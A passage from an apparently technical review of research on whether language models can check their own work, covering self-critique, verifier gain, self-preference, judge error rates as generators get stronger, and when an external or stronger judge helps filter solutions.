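Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, responded to the negative planning results with a more detailed version of this method. Their prompt states when each action is allowed and what it changes. The model then checks each action in turn against these conditions and writes down the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% correct without an outside checker, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Taking a majority vote over five critiques brought Gemini's results close to those with a perfect judge.

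These models date from October 2024, so some of the improvement may come from their being newer than the GPT-4 used in the earlier tests. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld with the same method, which suggests that the method requires some level of capability. Blocksworld also suits the method unusually well because the problem description includes every rule a plan must obey, whereas a judge of a maths argument or a web search has no complete list of rules to check against.

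### Reasoning models

The experiments by Huang and by Stechly used models from 2023 and early 2024. Today's reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering and often check their work as they go. They solve far more problems, but this checking corrects few of their errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a model's reasoning with what the model wrote afterwards. Most later reflections confirmed the first answer, and usually less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found that strong reasoning models gain little from judging their own solutions.

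Some rechecking still does harm. On a competition maths problem, the open model R1-32B found the correct answer, 220, with a budget of 4,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes). With 8,000, its reasoning raised the possibility that it had counted some cases twice, and it changed its answer to 198. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports this case and examines 80 in which longer reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer.

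Larger models do this less often. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that when their answers were challenged, small models gave up correct answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two rates were about equal. Equal rates still lower accuracy when most answers are correct. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then gives up 10% of its correct answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones, it loses eight correct answers and gains two.

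*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) contains the most relevant result for a store of solutions. On multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were almost right. GPT-4 had the opposite bias on graph colouring, where it rejected almost everything. Giving the judge explicit criteria made it more accurate, which fits the improvement Bohnet and colleagues achieved by listing the rules.

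How well a judge finds errors depends on whose errors they are. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K, the three R1 models still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, though the mistake remained in their written reasoning. Going by the paper's figures, all four models corrected only about 5% to 11% of their own wrong conclusions on GSM8K.

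The two situations are not quite comparable, because the researchers planted errors in problems that the models could mostly solve, whereas natural errors occur on problems the models find hard. A judge that checks solutions before they are stored also has to catch natural errors, so a self-evaluating model that does well on planted errors may do much worse in use.

More capable models are not necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model already avoids the easy mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to fix.

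### New information from tools

Self-correction is more reliable when the model receives information it did not have when it wrote the answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction works when the model has reliable external feedback or has been trained at large scale to correct itself. Later models that check their own proofs had this kind of training.

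In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a question, checks the answer with a search engine or by running code, and revises it if necessary. To test the effect of the tools, Gou, Shao and colleagues also ran the same loop without them, so the model had to supply its own evidence. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy on two sets of factual questions and on GSM8K, where it solved the problems by writing programs.

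| Benchmark | First answer | Critique without tools | Critique with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Search made a large difference on the factual questions, because a web page can contradict the answer a model gives from memory. Running the code added only 1.2 points on GSM8K. A code interpreter can show that a program crashes or produces an absurd result, but a program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem. With an older model, text-davinci-003, accuracy on a second set of maths problems fell from 84.0% to 80.7% whether or not the model could run code.

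How much a tool helps depends on whether its output could show that the solution is wrong. A test can do this if its expected result is known to be correct. Reflexion's programming agent wrote and ran its own tests, which provide weaker evidence. The tests ran outside the model, but the model wrote the expected results, so the program and its test can share a mistake.

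## Thirty-seven models judging themselves, their relatives and strangers

Tests of self-critique usually have a model judge only its own work, so they cannot show whether another judge would have done better. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan, Jin and Ren (2025) used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to compare how well models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models in other families.

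### Who judged whom

The 37 models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Sixteen are base models, trained only to predict text. The other 21 are post-trained, meaning they had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of a series as separate families, which makes seven families in total.

The nine benchmarks include school and competition maths, multiple-choice tests of common sense and academic knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle, including Sudoku. The judge read the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing, and then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so it gave a model no hint that it might be judging its own work.

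Most of the analyses used only some of the models:

| Question | Models used |
|---|---|
| How well does each model solve the problems? | All 37 |
| How does judging vary with the judge's skill, size and family? | 21 post-trained |
| Does the predicted gain match real resampling? | 12 (the three smallest in each post-trained family) |
| Does similarity between generator and judge matter? | The same 12 |
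| What does post-training change? | All 37 |

The models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, yet they count as strangers to the Qwen families. This probably makes the measured difference between relatives and strangers too small.

### Verifier gain

If a generator is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate but useless. Lu and colleagues therefore measure verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy. A judge that approves everything has a gain of zero.

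*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar measure with a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model answers the question five times and gets the correct $10 three times. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and a wrong one that adds an imaginary $2 bonus. The model's accuracy is 60% and the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 66.7%, so the gain is 6.7 percentage points.

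Verifier gain is also the most that resampling can add to accuracy if the system keeps drawing answers until the judge accepts one. Suppose the babysitting model keeps producing answers in the same proportions. The judge rejects 40% of them, and each rejection leads to a new attempt, so the final answer is a random pick from the accepted ones, two thirds of which are correct. If the system allows at most two attempts and keeps the second answer even when the judge rejects it, accuracy is 64%. With a limit of three attempts, accuracy is 65.6%, and it approaches 66.7% as the limit rises.

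To check the prediction, Lu and colleagues ran the resampling for all 144 pairings of 12 generators with 12 judges, allowing up to nine attempts per problem. The results followed the predicted trends, though they were noisy where the gains were small. Self-evaluation again produced the smallest gains. The largest model in this check had 14 billion parameters.

The prediction can fail when problems differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Precision is then 90%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But resampling leaves accuracy at 50%, because every attempt at the harder half is wrong. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy under resampling depends on the judge's trade-off between true and false positives on each individual problem. If each solution were judged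 once and stored only if accepted, 90% of the stored solutions would be correct, so verifier gain describes filtering for storage better than resampling.

### Strangers brought the largest gains

The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from their own family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the gain from self-evaluation was negligible. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall. They accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families, but a larger share of those from themselves or their own family.

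Post-training had a similar effect. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-evaluation. They gained more from judging other families, especially for Qwen3.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the generator changes along with the judge. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is also strong, and its remaining mistakes tend to be hard to spot. The same model's result on other families is an average over strong and weak generators. A generator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points of accuracy, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50.

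Song and colleagues measured the size of this effect by having four Qwen-2 base models judge one another's answers to school maths problems. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

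A fair test of whether a stranger judges better has to keep the generator the same. On the 72B model's answers, no other judge in the table did better than the 72B model itself, which added 2.3 points, and the smallest judge made the answers worse. Self-evaluation looks poor when that gain is compared with the average of 14 points the 72B judge added to its relatives' answers.

### Judges that write like the generator

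Lu and colleagues came closer to such a test by measuring how similar the models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar texts similar lists, and averaged the similarity of two models' solutions over all the problems. The more similar the generator's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

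As a second measure, the researchers calculated how predictable the generator's text was to each judge, using the average log-probability that the judge assigned to each token. Some generators write text that is predictable to every model, so they subtracted each generator's average across all judges. The remaining variation mainly reflects differences between judges on the same generator, so this measure is the better evidence that similarity itself matters.

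Across families, the slope was +0.459 for the false positive rate and −0.183 for verifier gain. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge for which the text is 0.1 per token more predictable accepts about 4.6 percentage points more of the wrong answers, and its gain is about 1.8 points lower. Within families, the slope was also positive for the false positive rate (+0.238), but close to zero for gain (+0.043). The subtraction does not remove the differences in capability between judges.

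*Chain-of-Models* (2026) kept the first model the same and varied the model that reviewed its judgements. On a test of bias towards authority, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0% when a model from its own family reviewed its judgements. GPT-4o, from a different developer, was a better reviewer on three of the four biases tested. However, GPT-4o differs from Qwen in more than its family, and the best reviewer depended on the bias.

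### Favouritism or difficulty

A model might accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own style, or because the problem is too hard for it. Self-evaluation cannot distinguish these causes, because every wrong answer the model judges comes from a problem it has just failed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on problems they solved badly.

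*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test to distinguish the explanations. A judge first chose between its own inferior answer and a better one. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior answer to the same question from another model, and had the judge choose again. A judge that favours itself should pick the inferior answer less often the second time.

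Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty about the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers, but the excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other models judged which answers were inferior.

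These judges chose between two answers, whereas a storage gate approves or rejects one at a time, so the percentages may not carry over. But if difficulty is the main cause, hiding who wrote a solution won't improve the judging much. A judge from another family would help mostly where it can solve problems the generator can't.

### A second look at work already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves. First, these models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Second, post-training makes a model's answers more alike, so another attempt often gives the same answer and the judge has few alternatives to choose from.

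A solution counted as self-checked if it contained any of 17 phrases, such as "let me verify", "double-check", "wait" and "I forgot". The share of self-checked solutions was 96% for Qwen3 and 73% for DeepSeek, but only 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Accidental matches are unlikely to explain such a large difference. A simple search for "wait" would also find "waiter", but matches of any kind in the older models' solutions came to no more than 2%. However, long solutions have more chances to match, and a single "wait" counts as much as a full recalculation.

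The meaning of the matches is less certain. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a similar list and found that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflections detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. The keyword count combines two uses of "wait" that *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes by whether the word comes before or after a sudden rise in the probability of the answer. Before the rise, the model usually uses "wait" to extend or reconsider its reasoning. After the rise, the model has already reached its solution and is double-checking it, which is closer to what a separate judge does.

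*First Try Matters* found that checking after the first answer mostly confirms it. In the eight reasoning models it covered, two of which were also in the study by Lu and colleagues, the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. So the built-in checks, at least those after the first answer, did not capture a large improvement that a separate judge would otherwise have made. These results better fit a more modest version of the explanation, in which a model that has already confirmed a wrong answer will probably confirm it again when asked to judge it.

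The same paper shows why a correlation across four families is not conclusive. When the researchers trained two models on worked solutions containing more reflection, accuracy rose by about four points, with 3.75 from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training that makes a model check itself more can therefore also make it a better solver, and better solvers have less to gain from any judge.

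Newer models can still gain something from judging themselves when the problems are hard enough. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models choose among eight of their own solutions to each of 86 competition maths problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems and chose a correct one for 41.9%. Jain reports that this recovered 36% of the available improvement, which implies that accuracy without selection was about 35%. Self-evaluation therefore added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20.

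Selection by a stronger judge from another family scored 3.5 points higher than self-selection, and selection by a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. This supports the capability rule, but on 86 problems the differences are just three and two problems, respectively.

### Why more pretraining can still help

Song and colleagues found that the relative gain from self-evaluation grew with the computing power used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This appears to contradict the finding of Lu and colleagues but may not, because the relative gain divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. A generator that is right 50% of the time and has a relative gain of 10% improves by about 5 points, while one that is right 90% of the time and has a relative gain of 20% improves by only about 2.

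When the judge reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gain rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gain, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues measure, did not. In the Qwen-2 table above, it was 0.64, 2.78, 1.97 and 2.28 points for the four models judging themselves, in order of size.

The two studies also used different models. Song and colleagues tested only base models, to keep the effects of post-training out of their results, while Lu and colleagues used only post-trained models in their main comparisons. More pretraining can improve a base model's judgement of its own work, and post-training can then reduce the gain, as it did for both Qwen families. The older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families still gained something from self-evaluation after post-training.

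The sizes of the gains are harder to compare. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem and measured the improvement within each problem, so rejecting every answer to an impossible problem earned no credit. They also reported results at the score thresholds that worked best, whereas Lu and colleagues asked the judge for a plain verdict.

### Puzzles and facts

Both studies found larger gains on problems whose solutions are easy to check. Lu and colleagues found that Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths benefited more than multiple-choice tests of knowledge or matrix multiplication, which offers the judge no obvious shortcut. Even an easy check requires some skill. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by selecting from its own solutions, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. On factual questions, all four gained less than one percentage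 point, although their accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so judging adds little.

This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models could recognise invented facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more gradually.

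The same gap appeared in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, 37 points above its 50% accuracy without the check.

Song and colleagues probably saw no such effect partly because of where the answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores, whereas a self-evaluating model has to reject a wrong answer that it found plausible enough to give. Song and colleagues also used older base models, which may explain some of the difference. Recognition is most useful when another model supplies the answer, because the judge can then approve a correct fact that it could not have recalled. For such facts, a judge may not need to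 be as capable as the generator.

A judge of this kind may still be too willing to agree. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of commercial models lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than to accept correct ones. More reasoning did not improve judging overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and wrong statements. The models were also worse at rejecting a wrong US chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week before or after the date in question.

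Judges from different developers can share these weaknesses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate on past closing values of the S&P 500 share index, but they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

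## How the judge's task changes with the generator's strength

Zhou and colleagues separated the generator's effect from the judge's by having 15 models judge one another's solutions in every combination. A judge's error rates depended on how hard the problem was, which model wrote the solution, and how skilled the judge was.

### Fifteen models in every pairing

Fourteen of the 15 models were open, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 university-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

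Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and these attempts measured both the model's capability and the problem's difficulty. A problem's difficulty is the average success rate of the 15 models on it, so "hard" means hard for this group, and current models might find some of the same problems easy. The judges saw eight attempts from each set of 64, half of them correct where possible, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

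Measuring difficulty this way requires an answer key. As a substitute, the researchers sampled eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the answers differed. The findings on difficulty stayed the same, so the owner of a solution store could estimate difficulty without knowing the correct answers.

### Hard problems make judges reject correct solutions

The judges accepted a larger share of the correct solutions on easier problems. The share of wrong solutions they accepted showed no clear trend with difficulty.

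Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they can misjudge a solution when their own answer is wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and returning either of the two that share a colour works, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o counted only the case where Bob returns the very ball Alice gave him, calculated the chance as 1/5 (on that reading it would be 1/6) and rejected the solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

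A judge that accepts only solutions matching its own answer can do worse than random guessing on hard multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, and it rejects a wrong solution only if the generator picked the other wrong option, which happens about half the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions, is about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

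If rejections are concentrated on hard problems, the store fills up with solutions to easy ones, which the generator could have solved again anyway.

### Strong generators make errors that judges miss

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The problems were the same in both cases, since the researchers used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may account for part of the difference, but nearly all the judges missed more errors as the generators improved. The judges were also slightly more likely to accept correct solutions from stronger generators.

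Weak generators tend to make errors that are easy to see. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well. When GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic maths errors and missing final answers, it found fewer of these in solutions from stronger generators.

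The effect on a store can be large. Suppose the weaker generator is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions from each. With the error rates above, precision is about 81% for the weaker generator and 91% for the stronger one. Filtering with the judge therefore raises precision by 21 percentage points for the weaker generator and by less than one for the stronger. The stronger generator still produces the better store, but almost entirely because its solutions are more often correct, since storing all of them unfiltered would have given a precision of 90%.

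### Where a more capable judge helps

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It looked different when Zhou and colleagues grouped the maths problems by difficulty:

- **Hard problems, with an average success rate of 20–30%.** Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges.
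- **Medium problems, at 40–50%.** Judging improved steadily with solving. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 70% for a model that solved about half.
- **Easy problems, at 90–100%.** Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

Even on medium problems, 30 extra points of solving ability brought only about five points of judging accuracy. On easy problems, the models differ little in solving ability, but some are still much better than others at spotting a subtle mistake, so the only way to choose between them is to test their judging.

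The capability rule would probably have excluded Qwen2.5-72B as a judge of Qwen3-32B, which was the better solver on the harder problems, and the 83% false positive rate suggests that this would have been wise. But a judge that satisfies the rule for both an old generator and its stronger replacement can still miss far more of the replacement's errors. Two Qwen3 models tested as judges with extended reasoning switched on rejected more wrong solutions as problems became easier, which the ordinary judges did not do consistently, but they too missed more errors from stronger generators. Telling the judge to solve the problem first did not remove this pattern either.

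### One judge for a weak and a strong generator

Weak generators gain more from a good judge because their errors are easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the 64 attempts at each problem and measured the share of the remaining solutions that were correct. Filtering reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a 75.7% reduction.

This result comes from 181 maths problems on which the models averaged a 70–80% success rate. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. Generators of low to middling strength gained the most, while the very weakest gained less because the judge also rejected more of their correct solutions.

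Judging can also use fewer tokens than solving. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time and wrote an average of 482 tokens per solution. When it judged solutions from the small model Qwen3-4B, it wrote 193 tokens per verdict, and 95.4% of the solutions it accepted were correct. However, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time without a judge.

GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, and when the generator was strong. In these situations neither judge helped much, typically adding 10 points or less. On language reasoning problems, both accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong solutions, and GPT-4o accepted more of them. GPT-4o was slightly ahead overall only because it also accepted more of the correct solutions.

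A cheap judge is therefore good enough here only in the sense that an expensive one would be no better. To see whether the expensive judge was worth paying for, the researchers compared the two on half of the problems, for which they had answers, and then checked the choice on the other half. Using the cheaper judge made the results only slightly worse when the two had similar balanced accuracy, but when GPT-4o was clearly more accurate, filtering with it also gave clearly better results on the second half.

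### Estimating a model's accuracy with a judge that is no better

The owner of a store of solutions may also want to know how often a new generator is right overall. To reduce the expense of labelling by hand, they can have a judge label thousands of solutions and use a small hand-labelled sample to correct for its average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this saves little hand labelling when the judge is no more accurate than the model being evaluated.

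The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With any method that is right on average, the judge's verdicts can make each hand-made label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

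The proof assumes that each solution is either right or wrong, that the labelled sample is random, and that the method does not model how the judge's errors vary from one problem to another. Comparing the judge's agreement with the model's accuracy also makes sense only where judging is about as hard as solving. If judging is much easier, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge, the saving can be larger. A more general version of the result, for the standard correction method, shows that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of four.

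The theorem concerns estimates of a model's accuracy, not decisions to accept single solutions. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge rejects 99 of the 100 wrong answers along with 99 correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, no more often than the model, so the limit applies. With the judge's help, each ground-truth label is worth at most about 1.8 labels used alone. But 801 of the 802 answers the judge accepts are correct, so it is excellent at screening solutions. A second judge that is also right 90% of the time might accept 50 wrong answers and reject 50 correct ones. Each label is then worth at most about 1.25, and one in 18 of the accepted answers is wrong.

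In practice, savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, the factor stayed below two for every model GPT-4 judged. Skipping the correction is also risky. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers in place of the answer key considerably changed the ranking of the ten best models.

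### Judges trained on the answers of older models

Some judges are specially trained on examples of correct and wrong answers. These examples come from the models available at the time, so the judge may work less well on later models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with nine generators, sorted into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. The older models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the newer ones solved 42–50%.

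The experiment used nine judges for each group of answers, produced by training three models with each of three methods. Each judge saw two answers from the same generator, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one, so the exact figures may not apply to checking solutions before storing them.

All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The nine judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the first group, and eight of them judged newer answers more accurately than older ones. The first group's drop in accuracy was therefore partly due to training on older answers, not just to newer answers being harder to compare.

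Replacing the old judge did little harm to accuracy on older answers, which changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. The researchers also gave three of the old judges extra training on newer answers. Two of them then judged newer answers about as well as judges trained on those answers from scratch, while the third remained 3.3 points behind.

Judges struggled more with new questions than with new generators. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did 2.1 to 10.2 points worse on questions that weren't in their training data than on familiar questions with new answers. Expanding a store to a new kind of task may therefore require retesting the judge, even if the generator stays the same.

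After a generator upgrade, the owner should measure the judge's two error rates again on labelled solutions from the new generator before letting the judge promote any of that generator's solutions. This applies whether or not the judge has had special training, since Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary models also miss more of a stronger generator's errors. The upgrade alone is not a reason to recheck the old generator's stored solutions, because it changes neither those solutions nor the judge that approved them. If the owner rechecks them for another reason, Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a judge trained on newer answers will assess them nearly as well as the old judge.

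### Compressed models and the tests they write

Owners also make changes that can weaken a model, such as compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. If the model writes tests for its own programs, compression can affect the tests as well as the programs. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) examined both effects in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*.

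The most extreme comparison was between a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and a one-bit version about a fourteenth the size. For each task, each version wrote eight programs and a set of tests. A selection rule then chose a program based on which programs passed the same tests. If the computer could not read and run any of the tests, the system chose the program in which the model had the most confidence.

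| Benchmark | Tasks with usable tests, 16-bit | Tasks with usable tests, one-bit | Chosen program correct, 16-bit | Chosen program correct, one-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 92.7% | 70.7% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| MBPP+ | 89.9% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 96.2% | 83.5% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.4% | 97.7% | 38.1% | 37.2% |

The one-bit compressed model produced usable tests for fewer tasks on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where both versions reached the length limit on about three quarters of the tasks, so the figure partly reflects how many tests they had finished by then. Usable tests are also not necessarily good ones. On BigCodeBench, the compressed model had usable tests for fewer tasks but ended up with more correct programs.

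The effect on the tests is clearer under milder compression. The researchers compressed a 7-billion-parameter coding model to four bits per parameter and had it make 50 attempts at each BigCodeBench task. When they selected programs with the benchmark's own tests, accuracy was 67.8% before compression and 67.9% after, so the model could still write correct programs. When they used the model's tests instead, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.5%. With a different four-bit method it fell only 0.8 points, and for a 32-billion-parameter model the change ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.5. Compression can weaken a model's tests without weakening its programs, but the loss at four bits is small and depends on the method.

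The same problem was worse for smaller models. On BigCodeBench, relying on the model's own tests instead of the benchmark's lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for the uncompressed 32-billion-parameter model and 15.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter one. Having a larger model write the tests, as the capability rule might suggest, made little difference. When Galanti and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter model's programs but replaced its tests with the 32-billion-parameter model's, accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+.

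They conclude that the larger model's tests left out much of the same behaviour. With 500 attempts per task on BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's tests often gave identical results for correct and wrong programs. Even a perfect selection rule using those results would have chosen a correct program on 18.6 percentage points fewer tasks than the model had solved at least once.

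## The same checking prompt given to the generator and to a stronger model

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed only the judge, whereas other comparisons often also change things such as the generator, the prompt or the way a verdict leads to a decision. The generator and a stronger model read the same candidate solutions with the same checking prompt, and one fixed rule turned their verdicts into a final answer. On each of three sets of maths problems, accuracy rose with the stronger judge and fell when the generator judged its own solutions.

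### How the system chooses an answer

The generators were three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B. The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. All three generators attempted GSM8K. Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B also attempted MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the maths questions in JEEBench, which come from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

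For each problem, the system goes through five steps:

1. The generator solves the problem four times, with enough randomness that the solutions can differ.
2. A program compares the four answers. If they all agree, the system returns that answer and the judge never sees it.
3. If they disagree, the judge receives the problem and one worked solution for each distinct answer. The prompt says that at most one can be right and that all may be wrong. It leaves out how many of the four samples gave each answer.
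4. For each solution, the judge quotes the facts in the problem that the method relies on and marks whether the solution used them as stated. It also marks whether each condition the method needs is met, then labels the solution sound or flawed.
5. If exactly one solution passes every check, its answer wins. If several pass, the one with the most votes wins. If none passes, the system keeps the majority answer.

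The usual alternative, self-consistency, always returns the majority answer. Neither method can return an answer that is missing from the four samples.

Half of the problems were originals and half were altered versions in which a model had changed one condition. In about half of the altered problems, the method that suited the original still produced an answer, but a wrong one, which Agrawal and colleagues call the trap.

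### The stronger judge gained and the generator lost

The table compares both judges with the majority vote. A fix is a wrong majority answer that the system replaced with the right one, and a break is the reverse. The last column shows what a perfect choice among the four samples would achieve.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Generator as judge | Fixes / breaks | Stronger judge | Fixes / breaks | Perfect choice |
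|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | −3.3 points | 18 / 57 | +5.0 points | 61 / 2 | 94.5% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | −2.3 points | 28 / 50 | +5.9 points | 59 / 1 | 68.8% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | −2.2 points | 33 / 50 | +3.5 points | 28 / 1 | 41.8% |

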